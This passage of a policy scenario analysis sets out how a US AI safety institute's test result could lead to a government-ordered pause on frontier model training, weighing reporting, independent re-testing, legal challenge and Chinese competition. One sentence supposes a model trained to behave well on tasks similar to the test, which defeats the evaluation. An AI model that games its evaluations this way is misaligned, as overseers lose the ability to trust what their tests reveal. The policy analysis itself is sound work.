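The other American developers might not hear about the test result, and the Chinese developer almost certainly wouldn't. The White House could withhold the report because it would embarrass an American company or reveal a weakness. If the story leaked, the public would hear about it from the company and unnamed officials, as it did in June. Even if the White House approved publication, Chinese officials would have no second test to check it against and could read the pause call as an attempt to protect the American lead. Commerce could send another export-control letter,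 but American staff could still continue training models.

In the strongest redesign, Congress has given CAISI's director a five-year term and moved its promotional duties to the trade agency. CAISI has published the rule and a fingerprint of the test in advance, and has already run the test on the leading Chinese open-weight models. A second evaluator, assigned by a clearinghouse, and Singapore's institute repeat the test, and each finds more than 20 misses. CAISI publishes on 25 January, and the Secretary then has 72 hours to order a halt or publish his reasons for refusing. Congress has also extended the FRONTIER Act's orders to cover every American developer training a more capable model.

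This version could fail on the first day if the test measured the wrong thing, or if the developer had trained the model to behave well on similar tasks. The President could dismiss the director and defend the dismissal in court. The Secretary could refuse to order a halt, but he would have to do so publicly, with three sets of results against him. A judge could suspend the order if officials had overstated what the evaluators found, the kind of mistake that damaged the 2010 drilling moratorium.

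Suppose instead that everything works, and the Secretary issues a provisional order on 28 January. If a final order follows, the halt can last until 12 June. The Chinese developer has better evidence than CAISI alone could have given it, but no American order binds it. If it continues at its normal pace, it will be about seven weeks behind on 12 June. To renew the halt, the Secretary would need to make a new finding just as the American lead was running out.
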